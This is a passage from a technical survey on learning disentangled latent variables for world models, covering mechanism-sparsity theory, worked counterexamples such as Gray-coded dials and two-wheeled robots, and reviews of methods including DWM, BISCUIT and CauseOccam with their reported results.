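An intervention that is either on or off has the same problem if it affects two factors and nothing depends on the past, because it provides only one comparison, between off and on, which cannot cover two directions. Dependence on the past can help, because the same intervention then has different effects in different states. Several interventions with the same unknown targets would also be enough if the researcher knows that they share those targets. Ahuja and colleagues use this kind of group label.

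The two-link arm described earlier shows that real dynamics can provide such variation. A torque at the shoulder accelerates the elbow as strongly as the shoulder when the elbow is at a right angle, but twice as strongly when the arm is straight. The ratio changes with posture, so the torque's effects cover two independent directions. In the first version of the theory, Lachapelle and colleagues conjecture that realistic transitions are complex enough to provide this variation. The arm supports the conjecture, but a torque at either joint affects both joints, so the rule still allows them to mix.

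The factors also must not affect one another within a single step. Lachapelle and colleagues consider this reasonable if the steps are short enough, since causes take time to act. The assumption can easily fail at a camera's frame rate. If a robot lifts a cup with a spoon in it, both have moved by the next frame, and any random jerk of the gripper moves them together.

The independence behind this assumption helps rule out wrong codes. Suppose a code stores the robot's distance from the tree in place of the robot's position. Steering the robot still changes one coordinate, so counting changed values does not exclude this code. But any random movement of the tree changes both the tree's coordinate and the distance. If the tree and the robot have equal noise, these two coordinates have a correlation of −0.71 given the past, which violates the independence assumption. This argument works only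 if the tree moves at random. The theorem assumes that every factor can take any real value at every step, which is not true of a real tree or of the cells in the 8-puzzle.

The theory also assumes that the decoder is invertible, apart from noise, so a single image must determine every latent variable. An object hidden behind another breaks this assumption. So does speed, which is part of the state of most robots but is not visible in one image. Two identical balls also break it, because swapping them changes the latent state but not the image. The theory further assumes that the number of latent variables is known. Bizzaro and Serafini's method is far from this setting, since it has many spare bits and learns no action graph.

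The last difficulty is that the theorem compares only models that reproduce the data distribution exactly, which would require unlimited data, enough capacity and successful optimization. It does not show how a small error in the fit affects the entanglement. The learned graph must also be as sparse as the true one, whose number of arrows is normally unknown. In practice, Lachapelle and colleagues limit the expected number of arrows during training.

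*DSReg* (2026) addresses part of this problem. It recovers individual latent variables without a decoder, using a sparsity penalty on a Jacobian of dependencies, and its guarantee is stable to estimation error. It builds on the theory of LeJEPA and therefore assumes Gaussian latent variables. As with the rule for actions, factors with the same pattern of dependencies can't be distinguished without further information.

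*World Action Verifier* (2026), a paper on self-improving world models, assumes complete disentanglement through mechanism sparsity in one of its proofs. The proof treats the learned blocks of variables as the true ones, so it applies only to environments that meet the requirements for complete disentanglement.

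## Cases in which the most local code is the wrong one

A locality prior selects the true variables only if no other code changes less, and often another code does. The dial, lamp, wheel, heated-room and wallpaper examples below are original derivations, not published results, and most take a few lines of arithmetic to check.

### Five codes for a dial

Suppose an agent turns a dial with eight positions, one notch at a time in either direction, and the dial spends equally long in each position. The only factor is the position. The table compares five ways of storing it in bits.

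| Code | Bits | Bits flipped per notch | Standard deviation of each bit | Average absolute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 3 | 0 | 0 | none |
| One-hot (one bit per position) | 8 | 2 | 0.33 | 0.14 |
| Ordinary binary numbers | 3 | 1.75 on average | 0.50 | 0 |
| Gray code | 3 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Four overlapping half-dials | 4 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

A constant code is the most local of all, since it never changes. A variance term rules it out, and without one, Bizzaro and Serafini's model performed no better than chance.

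A one-hot code flips exactly two bits whenever the state changes, however large the change. If each arrangement of the 8-puzzle had its own bit, a legal move would flip two bits, the same as the number of cells the move changes. Shuffling the whole board would also flip two, so we can't learn anything about the puzzle from the number of flips.

One-hot codes also have very simple dynamics, in which each action multiplies the code by a fixed matrix. Kuang, Dagade and colleagues (2026), in *LpWM*, prove that one-hot codes with these dynamics can approximate any deterministic system with a bounded state space in which nearby states have nearby successors. The codes are large, because dividing each of d coordinates into n intervals takes nᵈ bits. With six coordinates, halving the error takes 64 times as many bits. Kuang and colleagues treat the one-hot code as an ideal limit, not a practical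 code, but it shows that a code can have few flips and simple dynamics without separating any factors.

The variance term excludes one-hot codes too. With 64 equally frequent states, each bit has a standard deviation of only 0.12, far below the target of almost 0.5. The correlation term helps much less, because the correlation between any two bits is only −0.016. In a batch of 256 images, even independent bits have an average absolute correlation of about 0.05 by chance.

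The Gray code is harder to exclude. It orders the patterns so that neighbours differ in one bit:

000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100, and back to 000

Every pattern occurs equally often, so the bits are fully independent and each is on half the time. One flip per step is within the example window of one to six, and a predictor can learn the transitions perfectly. The code therefore satisfies every term of Bizzaro and Serafini's loss, as does a K-bit version for a ring of 2ᴷ positions. But the last bit is on in positions 2, 3, 6 and 7, which form two separate arcs of the dial, so it has no natural meaning by itself. A linear probe would not reveal the problem, because a plane can separate any corner of a cube from the others, and the probe would therefore identify every position correctly.

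The half-dial code is easier to interpret than the Gray code. Each bit records whether the pointer is in a particular half of the dial, and each bit's half starts one notch after the previous bit's. Both codes flip one bit per notch, but the half-dial code has a higher loss because the loss penalizes correlations between bits.

One fix is to judge the bits as a group. Turning the dial flips each of the three bits at some position, while switching a lamp beside it should flip none of them. A record of which actions ever flip which bits would assign all three to the dial. The user has to supply more knowledge to get a readable variable within the group, for instance by declaring in advance that one variable is an angle, as Delliaux and colleagues do.

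### When an action really changes two things

Grouping bits by action fails if the code has already mixed the factors. Suppose a room has two lamps, and bits b₁ and b₂ record whether each is on. Button A switches lamp 1, and button B switches both. A code could replace b₁ with b₁ XOR b₂, which is 1 when the lamps differ. The table also includes a button C, which switches only lamp 2.

| Button | Lamps switched | Flips in (b₁, b₂) | Flips in (b₁ XOR b₂, b₂) |
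|---|---|---|---|
| A | lamp 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | both | 2 | 1 |
| C | lamp 2 | 1 | 2 |

If the room has only buttons A and B, each flips a single bit in the recoded version, so minimizing flips selects the wrong code. The other loss terms do not help, because if b₁ and b₂ are independent and each is on half the time, the recoded bits are too. Bizzaro and Serafini's example window allows up to four confident flips, so it would not distinguish the codes. A window of one to two flips, which in practice allows only one, would favour the recoded version.

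Adding button C helps only if the agent presses it often enough. If the agent presses all three buttons equally often, the two codes average the same number of flips. In general, the code with the fewest flips is the one in which the least-used button flips two bits, so the true code has the fewest only if the agent switches both lamps together less often than it switches either lamp alone. Changing how often the agent presses each button can change which code has the fewest flips, but collecting more data at the same frequencies cannot.

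The continuous version is a robot with two wheels. "Forward" turns both wheels by 1, and "spin" turns the left wheel by 1 and the right wheel by −1. In the true code, the two commands change four coordinates in total. If the model instead stores the sum and the difference of the wheel angles, they change only two.

The sum and difference indicate how far the robot has travelled and which way it faces. They may well be better for navigation, but they are worse for detecting that one wheel is slipping. More generally, whenever n actions have fixed, linearly independent effects on n variables, some code gives each action its own variable. Minimizing changes then recovers the controls that the robot's designer chose, which may not match its parts.

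The wheels violate the assumption of Ahuja and colleagues that each action changes only one latent variable. If training still allows only guesses with one nonzero entry, the sum-and-difference code fits perfectly, so the violation doesn't show up in the training error. The wheels also violate the sufficient-influence condition of Lachapelle and colleagues, because each command always affects the wheels in the same proportions. The learned graph can therefore have two arrows instead of the true four.

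If the wheels slip by varying amounts, a forward command usually changes both the sum and the difference, which makes the false code only as local as the true one. For the true code to be more local, the robot also needs commands that turn one wheel alone. Lachapelle and colleagues describe another source of variation, in which an intervention suspends the usual motion of several factors. Its effect varies because the motion it cancels differs from state to state.

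### Shrinking the code

A count of changed variables has no useful gradient, so researchers often penalize the sum of absolute changes instead (an L1 penalty). Training can lower this penalty by shrinking every latent variable, without reducing the number that change. In the earlier example of two sliders, the two actions cause absolute changes totaling 2 in the true code and 2.83 in the rotated one. Dividing the rotated code by ten reduces its total to 0.28, and the predictor only has to adjust its weights to compensate.

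*Sparse Coding with Multi-layer Decoders using Variance Regularization* (Evtimova and LeCun, 2021) describes this evasion for penalties on a code's values rather than its changes. If a linear decoder D reconstructs an image as Dz, the decoder cD produces the same image from z/c. Without a limit on the decoder's weights, they grow arbitrarily large in training while the codes become arbitrarily small.

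The usual remedy is to fix the length of each column of D or to penalize large weights, but it is unclear how best to do this in a decoder with several layers. Evtimova and LeCun instead penalize any latent variable whose standard deviation over a batch falls below a threshold. *Least Volume Analysis* (2024) proposes limiting the decoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can magnify the distance between two latent states, by setting the largest singular value of every linear layer to 1. Very different images then need very different latent states.

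A world model without a decoder has to rely on something like the variance threshold. If the sliders are independent and have equal variance, the threshold makes the true code score better again, with absolute changes that add up to 2, compared with 2.83 in the rotated code. The threshold does not help with the robot's wheels, where the absolute changes add up to 4 in the true code and 2.83 in the rotated one.

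### Simpler dynamics in the wrong variables

Penalties on dependencies can fail in a similar way. The two-variable rotation in the introduction, which removed the links between variables but spread the action over both, is a special case of an example by Lachapelle and colleagues. In the general version, d latent variables follow

next z = Wz + a·e₁ + noise

where W is a symmetric matrix, e₁ is a vector with a 1 in the first position and zeros elsewhere, and the noise is independent and equally strong in every variable. A rotation can make any symmetric matrix diagonal, W = UDUᵀ. In the code Uᵀz, each variable therefore depends only on its own past, but the action generally reaches all of them. If W has no zeros, the true code has d² + 1 links and the rotated one has 2d. With ten variables, that is 101 against 20, so the false code's advantage grows with the number of variables.

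A row of ten equally large rooms that exchange heat with their neighbours is an example. If the first room has a heater, the temperatures have 28 links among themselves and one from the heater, for a total of 29. The rotated code has only 20. It stores the average temperature and nine patterns of difference across the row, each of which fades at its own rate. Physicists use such patterns to solve heat problems, but finding the temperature of room 4 requires combining all ten variables.

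Counting only the links from actions reverses the preference, because the heater affects only one true variable but all ten rotated ones. But this isolates only the first room, so the other rooms would need heaters too. Changes in the dynamics can also help. Lachapelle and colleagues' general theorem on temporal links excludes fixed linear dynamics, which they call "too simple" for disentanglement. Opening and closing different doors would change the links between rooms, and no single rotation would remove all the links for every arrangement of doors.

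Lachapelle and colleagues also give an example in which the true code has no advantage to begin with. It is the variant of the earlier scene with a tree, a robot and a ball in which the robot follows the ball. Without help from actions, a factor can depend on another factor's learned variable only if the other factor has at least the same incoming and outgoing links. The robot and the ball have identical links, because all three objects influence each of them and each influences only the robot and the ball. The theory therefore allows a code that stores, for example, their midpoint and the gap between them. The tree stays separate because neither the robot nor the ball influences it.

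Actions can fix this because the guarantees from the two graphs combine, as Lachapelle and colleagues prove. If a remote control acts only on the robot, the robot's position gets its own latent variable, although the ball's position may still depend on both learned variables. To separate the ball as well, the data would need another action that acts only on the ball, such as a recorded kick.

### Factors that no action touches

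Another problem is that something that never changes during an episode, like the tree in that scene, can be mixed into other variables without adding any state changes. Suppose the wallpaper is red in some episodes and blue in others, and the agent can switch a lamp but cannot change the wallpaper. The bit "the lamp is on" flips as often as the bit "the lamp is on and the wallpaper is blue, or the lamp is off and the wallpaper is red". If lamp and wallpaper are independent and evenly split, the second bit is also independent of the wallpaper, so no term of the Boolean loss distinguishes a code that uses the first bit from one that uses the second.

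A linear probe is guaranteed to detect such a mixture only if the code has no spare bits (see the introduction). The continuous counterpart of this mixture is the earlier example of a code that stores a robot's distance from a stationary tree instead of the robot's position.

Fixing this requires the untouched factor to change. If a decorator replaces the wallpaper but leaves the lamp alone, one bit changes in the true code and two change in the mixed code. Natural changes would also work if they usually affect one factor at a time.

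### Changes the agent did not cause

A penalty on the difference between successive states can also favor the wrong code when the state changes on its own, because it counts every change as an effect of the action. Ten balls rolling across a table change twenty coordinates at every step, whatever the agent does. The code with the lowest penalty may be one that leaves out the balls.

Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *DWM*, separate the two sources of change. They define the world effect as the change that would be expected from the same history if the current action were zero, and the action effect as the rest:

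- world effect = E[next z | same history, action = 0] − z
- action effect = (next z − z) − world effect

Suppose a block on a slope moves by (2, 1) during a push, and would have slid by (0, 1) without it. The total change involves two variables, but the action effect is (2, 0), which involves only one. The slide and the action effect add up to the total change by definition, even if the push and gravity interact, because the action effect includes any interaction.

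The method adds a second output, the world head, to an existing model during training. For each history in a batch, the program replaces the actual action with one from another example. A contrastive loss trains the world head to give similar outputs for the same history under both actions, and different outputs for different histories. Subtracting the world head's output from the full prediction leaves the action component, and another loss term pushes the two parts to be perpendicular. After training, the program discards the world head.

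Zhang and colleagues tested this on LeWM, a world model without a decoder, in three tasks to which they added a persistent world effect. The table gives the percentage of planning attempts that succeeded.

| Task | Added world effect | LeWM without the effect | LeWM with it | LeWM plus DWM with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PushT (push a block to a goal) | gravity makes the block slide | 94 | 32 | 44 |
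| Reacher (move an arm to a pose) | gravity pulls on the arm | 82 | 60 | 70.7 |
| TwoRoom (navigate to a target) | constant drift | 94 | 60 | 76.7 |

Part of LeWM's decline probably comes from the tasks, since leaving a sliding block at a goal is hard even with a perfect model. DWM recovered some of the loss in each task and made no clear difference when there was no world effect. It also raised success by 10.2 percentage points on average when added to another model, DINO-WM, and from 36.8% to 42.8% in a task where a cup must catch a ball on a string. These success rates are averages over three planner seeds, or two in the cup task, so they do not show how much results vary between training runs.

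More data alone did not have this effect. When Zhang and colleagues retrained LeWM on pushing data in which 30% of the frames had a zero action, it succeeded 30% of the time, about as often as before. DWM also kept its advantage under two gravity directions absent from training, with 44% success against 30%.

Its predictions also improved. In the pushing task, one-step prediction error fell by 90%, from 0.372 to 0.038, but each model's error is measured in its own latent space, and the scales of those spaces may differ. The arm task avoids this problem by measuring error in joint angles, and there the error fell by 30%, from 0.046 to 0.033 radians.

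It is less clear that the world head learns the world effect as defined. No loss term compares its output with what happens after a zero action, and any function of the history that ignores the action and distinguishes between histories would satisfy the contrastive loss. Zhang and colleagues show that the world head's output hardly varies with the action (the variation is at most about 1% of the full prediction's variance), but the training rewards this lack of variation. In an ablation on the pushing task, the contrastive loss alone raised success from 32% to 40%, and the perpendicularity term added 4 points, or two of the 50 attempts.

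DWM also does not limit how many variables an action changes, and Zhang and colleagues did not test whether single latent variables match single factors. Nor did they try a locality penalty on the action's effect alone, which would no longer penalize the motion of the rolling balls. Such a penalty would also need a zero action that means doing nothing. Zero torque meets this requirement, but for a robot that receives target angles, zero is a command to move to the angle zero.

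## Learning which latents each action affects

To apply the theorem on sparse action graphs, a training program has to find the latent variables and the graph together, because arrows mean nothing without variables to connect. Lachapelle and colleagues do this with a variational autoencoder, an autoencoder that treats the latent state as uncertain. For each image, the encoder outputs a mean and a variance for every latent variable, and the program draws a latent state from these Gaussians. The decoder reconstructs the image from that state. In addition, each latent variable has its own small network, which predicts its next mean from the previous latent state and the action. Training maximizes

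fit = Σₜ E[ log p(xₜ | zₜ) ] − E[ KL( q(zₜ | xₜ) ‖ p(zₜ | past, actions) ) ]

The first term is larger when reconstructions are more accurate. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two distributions differ. Here it compares the distribution q that the encoder infers from the current image with the distribution p that the transition networks predict. The sum is a lower bound on the log-likelihood of the data.

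### Arrows as coin tosses

Each transition network receives its inputs through a mask of zeros and ones, and this mask is the learned graph. If the entry that links action 3 to latent variable 5 is 0, the network for variable 5 receives a zero in place of that action. Ten actions and ten latent variables give 100 entries and about 10³⁰ possible masks, far too many to try. Gradient descent can't adjust the entries directly, because they can only be 0 or 1.

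Lachapelle and colleagues therefore make each arrow random, on with probability σ(γ) = 1/(1 + e^−γ), and train the number γ. For γ = 2, the arrow is on 88% of the time. Gumbel-Softmax provides the gradient. It adds random noise L to γ, drawn from a distribution chosen so that γ + L is positive with probability σ(γ). Instead of switching the arrow from off to on when γ + L crosses zero, it uses a smooth curve, σ((γ + L)/τ), whose steepness depends on the temperature τ. Training can then raise γ for arrows that improve the predictions and lower it for the rest.

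If training only maximizes fit, there is little reason to switch any arrow off. In the first version of the method, Lachapelle and colleagues therefore subtracted a penalty from the fit: a weight α times the number of arrows. An arrow stays only if it improves the fit by more than α. The right α depends on the noise and scale of the data, and a user can't tell in advance how many arrows a given α will leave.

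Lachapelle and Lacoste-Julien replaced the penalty with a cap, which the extended version keeps:

maximize the fit, subject to Σ σ(γ) ≤ β

The sum runs over all possible arrows, so it is the expected number that are on, and the user chooses the cap β on that number. The program still penalizes each arrow, but it raises the penalty while the graph exceeds the cap and resets it to zero as soon as the graph meets the cap. According to Lachapelle and colleagues, this improves training and makes tuning easier.

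The cap starts at the largest possible number of arrows, because a tight cap at the start would remove arrows before the model had learned the latent variables. It falls linearly over the first 150,000 of 300,000 iterations, then stays at its final value. If the target is 20 arrows out of 100, the model loses one arrow every 1,875 iterations on average during this decline.

The cap applies to the expected number of arrows, so 40 arrows that are each on half the time also satisfy a cap of 20. But the model would then lose each arrow's input in half of its training steps, so the fit term should usually push each arrow's probability of being on towards 0 or 1.

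### A score for partial disentanglement

Lachapelle and colleagues measure the error of a learned graph by pairing each latent variable with a factor, as MCC does, and counting the arrows that differ from the true graph. They report this count as a share of all possible arrows (the normalized structural Hamming distance).

For the latent variables, MCC is too strict when the theory expects some factors to stay mixed. R, the average correlation that a linear regression on all the latent variables achieves, is too lenient. They therefore introduce a score between the two:

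R_con = (1/n) Σᵢ corr(zᵢ, linear prediction of zᵢ from its permitted latent variables)

A latent variable is permitted for a factor if the identifiability theory, applied to the true graph, allows the factor to depend on it. Suppose the same pushes affect both coordinates of a ball, and the learned representation rotates the coordinates by 45 degrees. MCC is 0.71, but R_con is 1 because both latent variables are permitted for each coordinate. If the representation instead mixed two factors that respond to separate actions in the same way, R_con would also be 0.71.

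MCC is never higher than R_con, which is never higher than R. If every action affects every factor, all latent variables are permitted and R_con equals R, so a high R_con alone does not show that the factors have separate variables.

### Ten factors behind a random network

The extended paper's experiments use synthetic vectors instead of images. A random neural network turns ten factors into 20 observed numbers, with slight noise added. Each data set has a million examples, and the model always has the correct number of latent variables. Some data sets have ten actions but no influences over time, and others have influences over time but no actions. The model therefore never has to learn both graphs at once, although a world model normally would.

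In the simplest data set with actions, the mean of each factor is the sine of its own action. In a harder one, the links form a ring in which each action affects two factors and each factor responds to two actions. Both graphs permit complete disentanglement, as do two graphs over time. The cap raised MCC and lowered graph error on all four, and on the ring it brought MCC close to 1 and graph error close to 0.

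The iVAE baseline uses the actions but no sparsity, while the TCVAE baseline ignores the actions and favours independent latent variables. For the data over time, the baselines were TCVAE, SlowVAE (the model of Klindt and colleagues) and PCL, which learns to recognize pairs of successive observations. Most baselines had a high R but a low MCC, so they encoded the factors but mixed them together.

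The ring was also tested with purely linear action effects, for which sufficient influence does not hold. MCC still rose from 0.62 without the cap to 0.86 with it, compared with 0.61 for iVAE. A code that gave each action its own latent variable would need only 10 arrows here, half the true number. But it would also correlate the noise of different latent variables, violating the model's assumption of independent noise, which may be why the true code kept part of its advantage. With linear influences over time, the cap did not improve MCC.

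Lachapelle and colleagues also sampled random graphs in which each possible arrow from an action to a factor exists with a fixed probability. For these graphs, they set the cap to the true number of arrows.

| Probability of an arrow | MCC without cap | MCC with cap | R with cap | Graph error with cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.00 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.01 |
| 40% | 0.67 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.06 |
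| 60% | 0.69 | 0.88 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 90% | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.97 | 0.21 |

The best result came from graphs in which an action affects four of the ten factors on average. This fits the theory, which does not require each action to affect only a few factors.

The low scores for the sparsest graphs probably come from the data. At 10%, the chance that none of the ten actions affects a given factor is 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. Such a factor has a standard deviation of only 0.01, the same as the noise on each observed number, so it is almost undetectable. If a model recovered the affected factors perfectly and the unaffected ones not at all, it would score 0.65 at 10%, 0.89 at 20% and 0.99 at 40%, close to the reported values of R.

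The cap did not help at 90%. The true and learned graphs are each missing about ten arrows. Choosing which ten to leave out at random would give a graph error of about 0.18, so the learned graph was no better than chance.

Random graphs over time gave similar results at low density. The cap raised MCC from 0.66 to 1.00 when 10% of the possible links between different factors existed, and from 0.61 to 0.82 at 40%. Nearly all of these graphs permit complete disentanglement in theory, so the lower score at 40% reflects difficulty in finding the correct graph. The learned graph had an error of 0.27 at that density.

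When the true graph allowed only partial disentanglement, some value of the cap brought R_con close to 1 on all four data sets, while MCC stayed well below 1. The factors that stayed mixed were mostly those the theory predicts. The baselines scored low on both metrics.

### Choosing the cap without the true graph

Outside such experiments, nobody knows the true number of arrows. Fit can't be used to find it, because there is usually a trade-off between fit and disentanglement. Lachapelle and colleagues instead use unsupervised disentanglement ranking. They train several models with different random seeds at each value of the cap, compute the MCC between the latent variables of each pair of models, and choose the cap with the highest median MCC. They reason that models that find the true variables will agree, while models that mix them will disagree because each mixes them differently.

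They exclude graphs with fewer arrows than latent variables, because on one data set agreement no longer tracked disentanglement when graphs were that sparse. On six of eight data sets, the procedure with this filter chose the cap that gave the lowest graph error.

Agreement between runs is weaker evidence that a code is correct when the simplest code is a wrong one. For the robot whose commands turn both wheels in fixed proportions, every run could learn the sum and difference of the wheel angles, and that code would rank highly.

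### Counters drawn as digits

Volodin's master's thesis, *CauseOccam* (2021), independently developed a similar method and applied it to pixels. Lachapelle and colleagues maximize the fit under a limit on the number of arrows. Volodin instead minimizes the number of arrows needed to reach a target fit, so the user has to choose an acceptable prediction error rather than a number of arrows.

Volodin also estimates each arrow's gradient differently, by comparing the average loss in a batch when the arrow is on with the average loss when it is off. The thesis shows that the expected Gumbel-Softmax gradient grows without limit as a probability approaches 0 or 1, which keeps the probability from reaching either value.

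The main test has five counters that start at zero and five actions, each of which adds 1 to one counter. The model sees the counters as small digits in an image of 5×19 pixels, with the pixels shuffled in a fixed order. It also predicts the reward and whether the episode has ended. Volodin expected a graph with 24 arrows:

- 5 from each counter to its own next value
- 5 from each action to its counter
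- 5 from the counters to the end of the episode
- 9 from the counters and four of the actions to the reward

The trained model learned a simpler graph. Four of its features corresponded to counters, but another tracked the number of steps since the start (R² = 0.989). Every action adds 1 to exactly one counter, so the five counters always add up to the number of steps, and the model can compute the fifth counter by subtraction. The step count needs no arrow from any action because it rises whatever the agent does, and it alone determines when the episode ends. Replacing the fifth counter with the step count therefore removes one arrow from an action and four arrows to the end of the episode.

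Volodin rightly calls this graph correct, since it predicts everything. But it fails as a disentangled representation of the five counters, because the fifth has no feature of its own and depends on all the others. In this trained model, the wrong variables satisfied the sparsity objective better than the right ones. Adding an action that does nothing would have removed the shortcut, since the number of steps would no longer equal the sum of the counters.

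In a small grid world, the method found one feature that responded to "left" and "right" and another that responded to "up" and "down". But training was unreliable. Some runs never reached the target fit, and others stopped at graphs with too many arrows, even in an environment with five variables and linear dynamics. Volodin mainly shows individual learned graphs, so it is hard to tell how often the method succeeds.

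### Binary interactions

Lippe, Magliacane and colleagues (2023), in *BISCUIT*, replace the count of arrows with a different assumption. Each factor has only two ways of evolving, one when the agent interacts with it and one when it doesn't. A hidden switch selects between them:

Iᵢ = fᵢ(action, previous state), with Iᵢ equal to 0 or 1

The switch may depend on the state, which avoids the fixed chart that contacts fill with arrows.

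An example with two sliders shows how the assumption helps. Suppose an agent can push neither, one or both sliders, and each push moves a slider by 1. Each true coordinate then changes by 0 or 1. In a code rotated by 45 degrees, one coordinate changes by 0, 0.71 or 1.41 and the other by −0.71, 0 or 0.71. A single on-off switch can't produce three values, so the rotated code does not fit the assumption.

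The theorem requires that no two factors have switches that always match or always oppose each other. It also requires the effect of an interaction to vary enough with either the factor's own value or the previous state. A different state-dependent effect for each moving object, for example, can provide enough variation with the previous state.

None of this requires sparse effects. In many cases, K factors need as few as ⌊log₂K⌋ + 2 different actions, or five for nine factors. If one of the five does nothing, the other four must affect at least 3.5 factors each on average, or two factors would be affected by exactly the same actions. Sparse effects also need not be binary. Assuming binary effects would lead to the wrong code for the two-wheeled robot, because its right wheel turns by 1, −1 or 0, while the sum and the difference of the wheel angles each change by one of only two values.

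For each latent variable, BISCUIT uses one small network to predict the variable's switch from the action and the previous latent state, and another to predict its next value. The switches begin as smooth functions and become steeper during training. For complex images, Lippe and colleagues first train an ordinary autoencoder, then train an invertible network that transforms the autoencoder's code to fit these transitions, so the reconstruction and disentanglement objectives don't compete.

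The BISCUIT paper compares its method with iVAE, with LEAP, which relies on varied dynamics, and with the mechanism sparsity method of Lachapelle and colleagues, in two environments. CausalWorld has a three-fingered robot that touches a cube. Its factors include the cube's state, the fingertip colours and three friction values, which the images show as colours. iTHOR is a simulated kitchen with 18 factors, such as the position of a plate and whether the microwave is on. The table gives the average share of a factor's variance (R²) that its matched latent variable explains, followed by the highest share that any other latent variable explains, which should be low.

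| Method | Robot and cube | Kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| iVAE | 0.28 / 0.00 | 0.48 / 0.35 |
| LEAP | 0.30 / 0.00 | 0.63 / 0.45 |
| Mechanism sparsity | 0.32 / 0.00 | 0.61 / 0.40 |
| BISCUIT | 0.97 / 0.01 | 0.96 / 0.15 |

In the kitchen environment, BISCUIT's main difficulty was separating the plate from the egg, probably because the agent can hold only one of them at a time. Lippe and colleagues copied the latent variables for a burning stove from one image into another that contained a raw egg. The decoder rendered a burning stove with a raw egg, although in the simulator the egg cooks as soon as the stove goes on.

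In the robot environment, none of the three baselines reconstructed the images adequately, and the arms and the cube were missing from their reconstructions. A model that doesn't encode the cube can't give it a separate variable. BISCUIT avoided this problem by training its autoencoder separately. The comparison therefore tests the training procedure as well as the assumption about actions, so the low scores for mechanism sparsity do not show that sparse effects are a poor basis for separating variables.

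In the kitchen, the baselines reconstructed most of the image, but the form of the action may have put mechanism sparsity at a disadvantage. The action is a click, given as two coordinates. Both coordinates matter for every object, since changing either one can move the click from the stove to the microwave. If the model received the action in this form, the true action graph had an arrow from both inputs to every factor that a click can change, even though each click affects few objects. A mask on the two coordinates could then remove almost no arrows. With a separate input for each object, the same clicks would have had a sparse graph.

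The same applies to a third environment, in which a robot arm touches coloured tiles and the action is the arm's position. BISCUIT recovered six or nine factors accurately there, and the baselines did not. Lippe and colleagues write that the assumptions of mechanism sparsity, including a sparse graph, mostly hold in this test. That is plausible for the links between factors, each of which they included with a probability of 40%, but less plausible for the links from the two-coordinate action.

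### A tunnel of real light

Simulated images come from exact rules, whereas a camera adds noise of its own. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested three methods on a real optical experiment. A box contains a coloured light source, two rotating polarizers and a camera. The five factors are the brightness of the red, green and blue light and the angles θ₁ and θ₂ of the polarizers. The polarizers scale the light that reaches the camera by a factor proportional to

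cos²(θ₁ − θ₂) + β₀

where β₀ is the small amount that leaks through even when they are at right angles. Reflections from the frames reveal the individual angles, so one image determines all five factors. A network trained with the true values as labels could recover them reliably.

The researchers also built a simulator that produces noise-free images from the same five inputs. They chose these methods:

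- Contrastive CRL compares data sets that differ by an intervention on a single factor.
- CITRIS learns from sequences and needs to know which factor the researchers intervened on at each step.
- Multiview CRL looks for the factors that two kinds of measurement share, such as an image and a sensor reading. It uses no actions.

Contrastive CRL reached an MCC of 0.89 on simulated images but only 0.29 on real ones. CITRIS failed on both, with an average R² between factors and their assigned latent variables of 0.12 on simulated images and 0.09 on real ones. Multiview CRL recovered the colours but not the polarizer angles, even when one of its two views measured the angle almost perfectly. It did about as well on real images as on simulated ones.

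None of these methods learns a sparse graph from actions to latent variables, so their failures don't show that this approach fails. Gamella and colleagues cite the method of Lachapelle and colleagues as part of the same family as CITRIS, but they tested only CITRIS, partly because its code was well documented. CITRIS is given the variables that each intervention targets, whereas a method based on sparse effects has to discover them.

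Contrastive CRL comes closest to using sparse effects, since it assumes that each intervention alters one factor's mechanism. Gamella and colleagues made sure this was true in both the real and the simulated data, so the drop from 0.89 to 0.29 seems to come from the images. The researchers attribute it to noise. They found no clear cause for CITRIS's failure. They left out a step from its original paper that uses the true factors to choose between models, because they considered it unrealistic to have that information. They also found that preprocessing and network design drastically affected some of the methods, even though they used the original code where possible and searched widely for good settings.

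Camera noise could also be a problem for mechanism sparsity, whose theory assumes that noise of constant strength is added to each image. In the tunnel, the light source flickers 2,000 times a second, and the polarizers change how strongly the flicker affects the camera. Tunnel data could test whether the method still learns the correct graph under such noise, but not whether real actions have sparse effects, because the researchers set the five factors directly and chose which ones each intervention would change.

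## Models in which the affected variables depend on the state

Lachapelle and colleagues' method learns masks that are the same in every state, so the masks cannot represent that a ball affects a robot only on contact. Without an arrow from the ball to the robot, the model mispredicts every collision, but with one, it can use the ball's position even when the ball is across the room, and may pick up a chance correlation.

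Suppose a robot shares a room with five balls, and each pair of objects touches in 2% of steps. A fixed graph needs all 36 arrows, 6 from the objects to their own next states and 30 between different objects. A graph that can change at every step needs only 6 + 0.02 × 30 = 6.6 arrows on average. Pandaram and colleagues measured this kind of switching in simulated robots.

BISCUIT's switches also depend on the state, but each indicates only whether the agent interacts with a factor. Several other models learn which objects or variables influence which others at a given moment.

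### A small set of graphs

In *Fine-Grained Causal Dynamics Learning with Quantization for Improving Robustness in Reinforcement Learning*, Hwang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) sort combinations of state and action into groups and learn one causal graph for each group. In their example of a home robot, only objects in the same room matter while the door is closed, but all objects matter once it is open. The model receives the true state variables, so it only has to learn the groups, the graphs and the predictions.

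For each state and action, an encoder computes a vector h. The program replaces h with the nearest of 16 learned vectors, e, and a decoder turns e into a probability for each arrow. Gumbel-Softmax again makes the arrows trainable, and the predictor ignores every variable without an arrow. The loss is

−log p(s′ | s, a, graph) + λ · number of arrows + ‖e − h‖² + β‖h − e‖²

The two squared distances look alike, but the first moves only e and the second moves only h.

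A grouping of states is useless if its correct graphs are no sparser than the fixed graph, as can happen when the groups depend on whether the lights are on. The penalty on arrows favours groupings like "door open" and "door closed", which let the model drop arrows. Hwang and colleagues prove that, with a small enough penalty, the model with the best possible score has the true graph for every group and the lowest average number of arrows that the number of groups permits. With enough groups, it also recovers the contexts, though it may split one context into several groups.

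The experiments use two environments. In Chemical, an action recolours one of ten nodes, and the change spreads to the nodes that depend on it. Normally the dependency graph is full, but when the root node is red, the other nodes depend only on the root. In the tests, the root is always red and the observations of some irrelevant nodes are noisy. In Magnetic, a robot arm has to reach a moving ball. A box attracts the ball only if both the box and the ball are red. In the tests, one of the two is black and the box is in an unfamiliar place. The table gives average rewards.

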